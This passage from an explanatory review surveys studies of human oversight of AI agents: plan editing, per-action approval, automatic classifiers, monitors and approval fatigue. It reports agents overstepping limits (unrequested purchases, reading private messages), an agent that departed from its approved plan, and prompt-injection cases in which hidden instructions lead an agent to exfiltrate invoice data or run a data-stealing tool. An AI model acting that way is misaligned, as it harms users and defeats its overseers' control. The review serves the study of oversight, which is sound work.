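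The failure in task 1 came from the design of the harness as much as from the model. Most current agents take as many actions as a step requires, so a plan with two trades in one step would not cause them a problem.

A stronger agent might also undo some of the damage that people cause. If it can still see the user's request, it may notice that an edited plan no longer cancels the Thursday alarm. But it may also treat the edit as an instruction and follow it. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen, but it probably depends on how the harness presents the edit.

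The findings about people depend less on the model. Participants trusted plans because they were orderly and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Newer models write plans that are at least as convincing, and a better model would not stop a person from deleting a necessary step.

### Step by step, phase by phase, or in conversation

Participants in the errand experiment had to edit the plan before seeing any result. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied people who could check the work as it progressed. They built three tools in which GPT-4 Turbo, a later and stronger OpenAI model, writes programs to answer questions about a data file.

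- The conversational tool lists its assumptions, writes the whole program and runs it. The user can only respond with another message.
- The stepwise tool works through one small goal at a time. For each, it shows assumptions that the user can edit, and then code that the user can also edit.
- The phasewise tool covers the whole task in three editable phases: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code.

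Eighteen people who regularly analysed data used each tool for two tasks, for a total of 108 attempts. Every task contained two traps. In one task, participants had to find the five highest-rated products by Nivea, but the file listed the brand under several names, and the ratings needed cleaning before a program could compare them. The AI never got the right answer by itself in ten trial runs of each task with each tool.

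The AI's unaided answer was never right, so the experiment is a good test of whether people find and repair mistakes, but it can't show whether they damage good work. The participants also knew their job was to find the AI's errors, so they had more reason to be suspicious than most users.

People completed 101 of the 108 attempts, but in 31 attempts they declared the task finished while an error remained, and the researcher then gave them a hint about what was still wrong. The final success rate therefore overstates their reliability, and the number of wrong declarations before any hint is a better measure of oversight.

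| Tool | Hints needed in 36 attempts | Attempts never completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | 13 | 1 | 543 s |
| Phasewise | 10 | 2 | 658 s |
| Stepwise | 8 | 4 | 588 s |

Participants received fewer hints with the stepwise tool but left fewer attempts uncompleted with the conversational one. Neither difference is strong evidence, because the difference in hints is not significant and one person accounts for three of the seven uncompleted attempts. The experiment was too small to rule out that step review prevents a useful share of errors. The times don't differ significantly either, though they are imprecise because participants were thinking aloud. In contrast, Zhou and colleagues' scheduled confirmations saved time on faulty runs.

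The questionnaire results were much clearer. People felt significantly more in control with the stepwise and phasewise tools, and found it easier to correct the AI and to verify its answer. Kazemitabaar and colleagues point out that this is perceived control, and that actual control still needs to be measured.

The interviews suggest why participants' feelings could differ from their results. One participant said that small steps made them think of unusual cases. Another felt less need to check the final answer after inspecting every step, which is risky when an error is visible only in the whole result. Several disliked that the stepwise tool didn't show what would come next. Participants also found the amount of information significantly more overwhelming in the phasewise tool than in the conversational one.

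Some of the benefit may have come from better information. The phasewise tool showed statistics for each relevant column of the data. In a task about Korean dramas, one participant saw from these statistics that some dramas had the genre "Unknown", which was one of the traps, and immediately changed the assumption. Both new tools also let people ask questions about the data in a side panel, which they did 82 times. The conversational tool had neither feature, so even a clear advantage for the new tools would not have shown that editing caused it.

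### When a correction erases later work

In the stepwise and phasewise tools, changing an early step regenerated everything after it, as a rewind does in LangGraph. The tools kept the old version in a separate tab, but any edits the user had made to later steps didn't carry over to the new version. This discouraged people from using the tools fully.

Participants noticed this and adapted. One was surprised to find that an earlier edit had disappeared. Another saw no way to go back without redoing the changes made since. A third avoided editing the beginning of the analysis, although that would have felt natural, because everything below it would be lost. A fourth worried about having to reread everything after each small change. Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that people avoided certain edits for these reasons. Some of those edits would presumably have improved the work.

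This encourages reviewers to make repairs late. An analyst who has already corrected four steps will be tempted to patch the final table instead of fixing the assumption that caused the problem. Yet in Epperson and colleagues' small study of AGDebugger, both people who rescued a failed run had edited messages near its beginning. If early edits are more effective, a tool that makes them harder to make discourages users from choosing the better repair.

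Participants wanted the tool to mark the parts that an edit had made invalid and leave the rest alone. A program can partly work this out for code by tracing which later lines use the changed data. This is harder for a plan written in ordinary sentences, because the text doesn't record which steps depend on which.

The AI also sometimes ignored an edited assumption when it wrote the code, so a user could make the right correction, see it on the screen and still get a program that didn't follow it.

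### Cocoa: dividing the steps between person and agent

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) let people keep some steps for themselves in *Cocoa*, a document editor for scientists. The user highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes a plan for answering it, such as listing topics, searching for papers and comparing their methods. A switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or to the user. The user can also rewrite the steps, run them all at once or one at a time, and correct each result before the agent builds on it, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list. When an edit makes the later steps unsuitable, Cocoa replaces them.

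Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields used Cocoa for one question from their own projects and a chat window for another. Both systems used the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search millions of papers. Participants rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chat, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. Their ratings of ease of use and of how useful and insightful the results were did not differ significantly between the two systems.

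Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. On average, the agent produced 12.9 items per step, such as papers or topics, and participants removed 2.1 of them. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's results were reasonably accurate. That is plausible, but participants could also have removed so few items because they overlooked irrelevant papers. The study did not measure how many errors they caught, which would require judging every paper independently and comparing the verdicts with what participants removed.

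In the recordings, people spent 34 percent of the session reading results without changing them with Cocoa, compared with 54 percent with the chat. They spent 15 percent of the session correcting results and completing steps with Cocoa, compared with 3 percent with the chat. Feng and colleagues see a shift from passive reading to active work. More correction is good if people corrected the right things, but the recordings don't show whether they did, or whether they missed more because they read less.

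Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week in their own research. In the laboratory, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially deciding on the main idea, reading papers closely and developing arguments. One usually kept the final step because it involved the project's new idea, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. This is a sensible way to divide the work. However, people who volunteer for a second study probably like the system more than most.

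Working in stages also let people stop an error before it spread. Two participants in the lab study checked the list of papers before letting the agent continue, one of them to avoid running later steps twice. But people lost earlier work here too. When Cocoa replaced later steps after an edit, some participants wished they could have kept the old ones because their results were still useful.

Because the study used a chat as its comparison, it can't separate the benefit of editing a plan from the benefit of seeing one. *SHRIMP* (2026), an experiment in which people direct a robot to set or clear a table, is designed to separate the two. It compares a robot that shows no plan, one that shows its plan, and one that also lets people edit its plan. Its three hypotheses concern perceived control, transparency and usability, though the experiment also scores whether the robot puts each object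 in the right place.

### Waypoint: commenting on a programming plan

Programmers now often ask a coding agent for a plan before it changes anything. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten of these programmers. Six said they skimmed the plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could undo it.

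Waypoint is designed to direct this limited attention to what matters. Its plans list the agent's assumptions and label each by what supports it, so that the programmer can tell facts found in the code from guesses. They also explain important decisions, list the alternatives the agent rejected, and give criteria for judging whether each phase is complete. Technical detail is hidden until the programmer opens it. The programmer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text, or add a criterion. The agent then revises the plan and starts coding only after the programmer accepts it.

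Sixteen participants, mostly early-career developers, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with their agent's ordinary plan mode. Half used Claude Code and half used Codex, both with models from 2026. The agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further help.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
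| Separate requests, questions and remarks | 54 | 83 |
| About tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| About what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| About how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Reviewers spent more than twice as long with Waypoint and asked for more changes of substance. They left 56 comments and edited the plan directly only twice, so the agent did nearly all the rewriting. Commenting avoids some of the mistakes that hurt the alarm plan, because the agent can adjust the rest of the plan to match a comment. As in Magentic-UI, the reviewer then has to check the revision. In both conditions, nearly all requests about the plan led to a change or a clarification.

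All 32 programs written with either version of the planning process passed every one of the researchers' tests, as did 16 further programs that the agents wrote without a plan. Because the tasks were so clear and the agents so capable, plan review could not improve the tested behaviour.

But the tests covered only part of the work. One program from the ordinary plan mode passed them all, although the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. Felder and colleagues therefore also checked whether the agents fulfilled 51 requests that reviewers had added to the plans. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary mode. Six of the seven unfulfilled requests in the ordinary mode concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small increments. Waypoint instructs the agent to run its checks and record the evidence while it programs,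 which may explain the gap better than anything the reviewers did.

Like Cocoa's evaluation, the study did not measure how many errors people caught. The researchers planted no errors in the plans, so a short list of comments might have come from a careless reviewer or from a good plan. Researchers did plant errors for *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). They gave people AI-written plans for five writing tasks and put one error, such as a missing or misplaced step, in each of three plans. The two sound plans are as important as the three faulty ones because they can show whether people object to correct plans.

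### Why greater willingness is not better oversight

After using Waypoint, people were significantly more willing to let the agent carry out the plan. This is an improvement if the plans had become better or people could judge them better, but it is dangerous if the plans only looked more trustworthy.

| | Sound plans approved (of 80) | Faulty plans approved (of 20) | Total approved | Share of approved plans that are faulty |
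|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 60 | 8 | 68 | 12% |
| New interface A | 72 | 12 | 84 | 14% |
| New interface B | 72 | 4 | 76 | 5% |

Both new interfaces make people more willing to proceed. People let through four more faulty plans than before with interface A, but only half as many as before with interface B. Interface A would still score higher on a questionnaire about willingness, which measures only how willing people are to proceed overall.

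Waypoint's evaluation offers some evidence for each reading. With Waypoint, reviewers asked for more tests and corrected more of the required behaviour, as one would expect if they were reading more critically. They also felt better able to judge the agent's assumptions. But a quiz about the code and the plan showed no significant difference in understanding, although 15 of the 16 participants said Waypoint had given them the better idea of what the agent would do. The quiz had only three questions, answered from memory, so it could have missed a real gain.

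The errand experiment is a reason for caution because most participants trusted faulty plans that were neatly laid out. Waypoint's plans are more detailed and show their supporting evidence, which could help a reviewer find a weak assumption or could reassure one who never opens the evidence. Felder and colleagues argue that people should approve a plan because of its stated terms and evidence rather than a general trust in the agent. To test whether Waypoint achieves this, they would have to give reviewers both sound and faulty plans and see whether reviewers are less willing to approve the faulty ones.

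### When editing helped and when it harmed

Whether editing pays depends partly on how often the agent is right. Let p be the share of plans that are right at the start, r the share of faulty plans that reviewers repair, and d the share of right plans that they damage. Editing increases the number of right plans only if

(1 − p) × r > p × d.

Suppose reviewers repair half of an agent's faulty plans and damage a tenth of its correct ones. If 50 of 100 plans are correct at first, editing repairs 25 and damages 5, leaving 70 correct. If 90 are correct at first, editing repairs 5 and damages 9, leaving 86. Reviewers who improve a poor agent's plans can therefore make a better agent's plans worse, so they have to become more selective about what they change as agents improve.

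The participants in He and colleagues' experiment were not selective enough in their edits. Among those who could edit only the plan, average success fell from 66 to 57 percent on tasks with correct plans and did not improve on tasks with faulty plans, where it went from 41 to 37 percent. Among those who could also control the actions, success was 65 percent with correct plans and 47 percent with faulty ones. They may have used this control to catch mistakes they had made while editing the plan, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

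Editing can also fix only those faults that are visible in the text being edited. Both currency trades were visible in one step of the plan, but the wrong route through Japan appeared only when the agent chose it. Even a visible fault may be hard to recognise if the reviewer doesn't know how the agent will interpret the step. He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step, so that people can see the effect of an edit before anything runs.

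The most convincing uses of editing involved something the agent could not have known. One Cocoa user limited a search to the conferences and journals they preferred. A developer using Waypoint wanted deleted bookmarks to remain recoverable for 30 days, with a notice of how many days were left, and the finished program did this. Both users only had to know what they wanted and didn't need to find an error in the agent's work. The same is true of the traveller when she adds to her plan that she must reach Lisbon the evening before the conference.

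An edit helps only if it affects the result. *The Default Trap* (2026) reports a test without human reviewers, in which plans told agents what information to look up first. In simulated shop and airline tasks, the agents largely obeyed, but their success rates hardly changed. Across all the groups tested, the effect of having a plan ranged from a loss of 19.4 percentage points to a gain of 8.3. Felder and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which found that good plans helped, poor plans were worse than none, and agents often departed from the plans they were given.

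One developer in the Waypoint study, working in the ordinary plan mode, asked the agent to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent therefore added a shared module to the plan, and the developer approved the revised plan. The agent then built the module but connected it in only one place and spread the remaining changes across 34 files. This departure from the plan was visible only in the finished code.

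## Experiments in which people approve or refuse single actions

An agent can depart from a plan its user approved, so many harnesses also ask the user to approve or refuse single actions before they run. Three experiments published in 2026 measured how often people refuse the actions they should refuse. The rates ranged from about 5 to 76 percent, but the tests had little in common beyond the choice between approving and refusing.

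### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running most commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for most of its subscribers, partly because of an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they worked in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's approval requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals.

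Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a hit rate of 13.6 percent. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published counts give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
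| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped only six more commands. They refused 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked but 5 percent of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too. If the two checks had made independent errors, about 100 commands would have got past both, instead of 110.

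Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless requests, which makes it harder to interpret how often they refused dangerous ones. In everyday use, people refuse about 3 percent of Claude Code's requests, and presumably nearly all of its requests are harmless. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If they refused harmless requests as often as ordinary users do, late in a session they refused dangerous commands only slightly more often than harmless ones.

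The drop from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Some of the drop could arise because testers who approve everything immediately get through more requests and are therefore more likely to reach 50.

Earlier research on computer warnings makes fatigue a likely cause. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to repeated warnings declined and only partly recovered overnight. In a second experiment, people who installed apps on their phones heeded privacy warnings less and less over three weeks. Both declines were smaller when the warnings kept changing their appearance. The paper also describes a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same message many times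 in quick succession, and only 14 percent noticed at once when its content changed.

Changing how an approval request looks might therefore restore some of users' attention, but it would not help users who read the command and don't understand it.

### Testers who had nothing to lose

Because the testers were not working on their own projects, they risked no real data when they approved a deletion and did not know which data mattered. Their hit rate may therefore be lower than an owner's would be. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a programmer working alone. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

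The experiment compared two ways of reviewing single actions. No group reviewed a plan or the finished work, so the result is not evidence that approving outcomes would have worked better.

### Where the classifier sits and when it asks a person

Anthropic calls the new default auto mode. According to its documentation, the user's own rules apply first and can allow an action, block it or force a request for approval. Most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder then run without review. The user can inspect and reverse those edits afterwards, so auto mode relies on outcome approval for them. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands that change something and most network connections.

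Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a classifier that approves or blocks an agent's actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from files and web pages. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps instructions hidden in web pages from reaching the classifier. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

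The second stage reduces needless interruptions but lets more harm through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the false refusal rate fell from 8.5 percent with the first stage alone to 0.4 percent with both. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the share the classifier missed rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

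When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval requests again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the requested action. Users can also approve actions from a list of recently blocked ones.

This fallback involves the user only when the classifier may have been too strict. As with Magentic-UI's guard, the system doesn't ask the user about an action the classifier wrongly allows, unless one of the user's own rules requires it to.

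Users might be good at catching some of those misses, because they know what they meant and don't have to infer it as the classifier does. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's shared history. The experiment gave people little opportunity to show this advantage, because testers working on an invented project had no such intentions of their own.

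Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment measured the hit rate of people who click through requests during other work, and careful reviewers may do much better. OpenAI's Codex also has a similar automatic reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions using it stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

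### When a command's wording hides its effect

Reading a request carefully doesn't help if it leaves out the relevant fact. The programmer Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's results, accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but doubts that it can stop every attack. He imagines a software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some model files using a named tool before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the tool steals the user's data.

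Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give an example that involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". What the command deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its entire history.

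The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the harness keeps the result; otherwise it restores the earlier state. In a test where the harm was hidden inside the tools that commands called, Caper let harmful results through in 7.8 percent of tasks, compared with at least 35.3 percent for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0 percent of matching tasks in which the tools were harmless.

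No people took part in that test, but a person could judge the same list of effects, as long as the command can run without a live connection.

### Approving everything, sharing the work or setting rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

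One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group first chose whether to allow, be asked about, or forbid each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review, then a person | Rules set in advance |
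|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time.

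The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. This group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which was 90 percent of the overreach that went ahead.

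It is less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. Selection could explain part of the difference, because people who dislike an action may choose "never" and so have no chance to refuse it later. But the 40 percent in the table already includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so selection can't explain the weaker protection overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

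Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group were not randomly assigned, because they joined late, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. The result does not depend on them. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap between the rules group and the approve-everything group was 25.0 points.

In the second group, the automatic review referred all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven actions that the task required to participants, and it allowed the other eight. If it had blocked those ten actions instead, it would have stopped all the overreach, but the assistant would have completed only 73 percent of the required actions and would not have booked the ride to the airport. With participants making the final decision, the assistant completed 97 percent of the required actions. However, participants blocked only 54 percent of the overreach, even though they knew that the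 assistant asked only when it was unsure.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In each group, 84 to 100 percent of the people who received the request let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them probably thought it was a good idea. Excluding that call, the group that reviewed every action blocked 68 percent of overreach instead of 60 percent. But preference doesn't explain all the approvals. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In the rules group, 56 requests were for actions that the same person had said the assistant should never take, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or approved the requests without thinking about them.

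Participants in all three groups felt in control. Their ratings did not differ reliably, and the group whose assistant overstepped most often felt about as much in control as the others.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person and asks about everyone else. The task in the simulated day required no private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two kinds of overreach without interfering with the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, perhaps because they couldn't know what the assistant would need later. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that reuses an approval only within set limits and asks again when an action goes beyond them. In a small study with 16 people, participants gave a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with this system and in 13.3 percent with an ordinary "always allow" button,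 which suggests that narrower rules are easier to accept.

### When permitted actions add up to a forbidden result

A participant could see from the request alone that the lounge pass was overreach, but in a cumulative violation no single request reveals the harm. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the file's contents with an earlier step and with the user's original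 restriction.

The researchers built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes this connection. Behind it, a program called a monitor records every file the agent reads or writes, and gives each new file the ancestry of everything that went into it:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are the files the agent used to make it, and L is the set of sources from which a file is derived. The sources of report.csv therefore include the raw invoices, whatever the agent names the file. Honest summary totals are also derived from the raw invoices, so the monitor also has to consider how the agent made the file.

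The screen shows the user's restriction in the user's own words, along with the exact file and recipient. A statement above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to judge whether it is one, and can open the records that support the statement.

Eighty volunteers tested the screen and three alternatives, with 20 people per version. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of them harmful, for 960 decisions in total.

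| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

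Reviewers with more information approved fewer harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones, so they might simply have become warier. Signal detection has a measure that separates wariness from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A reviewer who refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a d′ of 0. Pooling each group's decisions gives a d′ of 1.26 with the short description and 1.45, 1.60 and 1.77 with the fuller versions. More information therefore seems to have helped people tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

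Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The full log and the consequence screen contained the same facts, and the adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the screen. The 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so stating the consequence may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. The evidence that the screen saved time, about five seconds per decision, is somewhat stronger.

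The screen showed no benefit when a violation ran through a chain of steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a chain of several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

In the experiment with volunteers, the stated consequences were always correct. A working system would depend on the monitor, which the researchers tested separately. It flagged 107 of 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, and gave five false alarms at 120 harmless points. It detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations when it had its memory of earlier steps, but only 16 without it.

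If the monitor misses a violation, the screen doesn't show it, and a reviewer who has come to rely on the monitor's statement may look less closely. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this by deliberately showing people wrong statements. They also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this reduced successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. They suggest that people should decide the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, instead of confirming those it can settle alone.

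### Why the hit rates differ so much

| | Anthropic | Yan, every action approved | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 13.6% | 60% | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| False refusal rate | Not reported | 6% | 8% to 14% |
| Harmful requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| The person's job | A coding task, with approvals along the way | Supervising an assistant | Approving or refusing actions |
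| What counted as harmful | A clearly dangerous command | An action nobody had asked for | A breach of the user's restriction |
| What the person saw | The command | A plain description | Four versions, from a short description to the combined consequence |
| Reviewers | Paid testers on a coding study | People outside the software industry | Volunteers from social media |

Combining these figures would give a meaningless average. The testers, Yan's approve-everything group and the volunteers with the short description together refused 339 of 1,411 harmful requests, or 24 percent, but none of the three groups had a hit rate close to that. The combined rate is low mainly because three quarters of the requests came from Anthropic's experiment.

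What counts as a hit also differs between columns. A tester who approves a command that wipes a disk has made a mistake by any standard. Yan's task also counts approving $12 travel insurance as a mistake, but the participant may simply want the insurance. Yan's group has a d′ of 1.81, about the same as the volunteers with the best screen, but the two groups were solving different problems.

What people are looking for may matter more than how hard the request is to read. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and players knew they were supposed to spot them. They missed a third of the threats on average, but only 11.7 percent of openly destructive commands, such as one that erases everything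 on the computer. By contrast, Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent of their clearly dangerous commands. The two sets of commands differed, but a difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

People who had no reason to expect trouble also did badly in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Only 8.6 percent of the 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised the agent helping them with an everyday or professional task. But in these studies, the people who were not watching for threats also encountered fewer of them, and rarity alone can lower the share of threats that people catch. To separate the effects of expectation and rarity, researchers would have to vary the instructions and the share of harmful requests independently.

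Differences within a study are more informative, because the groups faced the same requests. The volunteers' hit rate was 31 points higher with the consequence screen than with the short description, but each decision took twice as long. At that pace, reviewing 50 requests in a coding session would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. People did 12 reviews in the experiment, and Anthropic's testers were refusing only one dangerous command in twenty by the time they had seen 50 requests. A harness that gives reviewers this much to read would have to request approval far less often.

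## How well people find errors in the steps they are shown

In the experiments on approving single actions, reviewers judged one request at a time. An agent that researches a question on the web leaves a much longer trace, and its mistakes may never trigger an approval request. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. Participants could read every step and view screenshots of the pages the agent had visited, but in the two studies that counted missed errors, they missed about half of the wrong answers.

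### An estimate hidden in a plausible total

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI, with all its usual controls. One task was to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one and carried on with the calculation:

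saving = 4 × (price of one day's tickets) − price of the passes.

If the estimate is $5 too high, the saving is $20 too high, but a family has no reason to find a saving of $140 less believable than one of $120. Many participants looked at the final answer first. Some opened the trace only if that answer seemed unlikely, so a plausible total gave them no reason to look further. Three of the six people noticed the estimate, and none of those three found the correct answer.

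The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had asked them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation.

The agent made these mistakes in how it handled missing information, not in what it clicked. If it had asked for approval of every action, the reviewer would have seen a series of ordinary visits to web pages. The agent could have shown the reviewer in one line what information was missing.

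Reading the trace isn't always enough either. In one pizza order, the log showed three items added when the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant noticed that the agent had left the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but trusted the answer anyway.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The cited text explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. The specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement completed. Participants judged finished runs with each summary and could open the original trace at any time.

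| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have worked in a similar way.

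This reasoning fails because wrong answers often come from reasonable processes too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable in 90 percent of the right runs and 80 percent of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the reviewer should put the chance of a right answer at

0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent,

which is hardly better than before. A reviewer who accepts every reasonable-looking run would accept 80 percent of the wrong answers. Now suppose that the summary mentions an estimated price in 60 percent of the wrong runs and 10 percent of the right ones. When a reviewer sees that line, the chance of a right answer falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why one specific assumption can be more useful than a whole flowchart.

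The process is still worth showing. One participant found an error because the agent's sequence of decisions never included checking whether the writer of a review had a child. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this one, but little about a step the agent carried out badly. Some participants found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text.

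The study is weak evidence that the specification is the best of the three. Each summary came with its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent the most time on the specification, which may have helped. Even if every judgement were independent, a gap as large as the one between 9 and 15 out of 23 would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time.

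### A faster interface with the same hit rate

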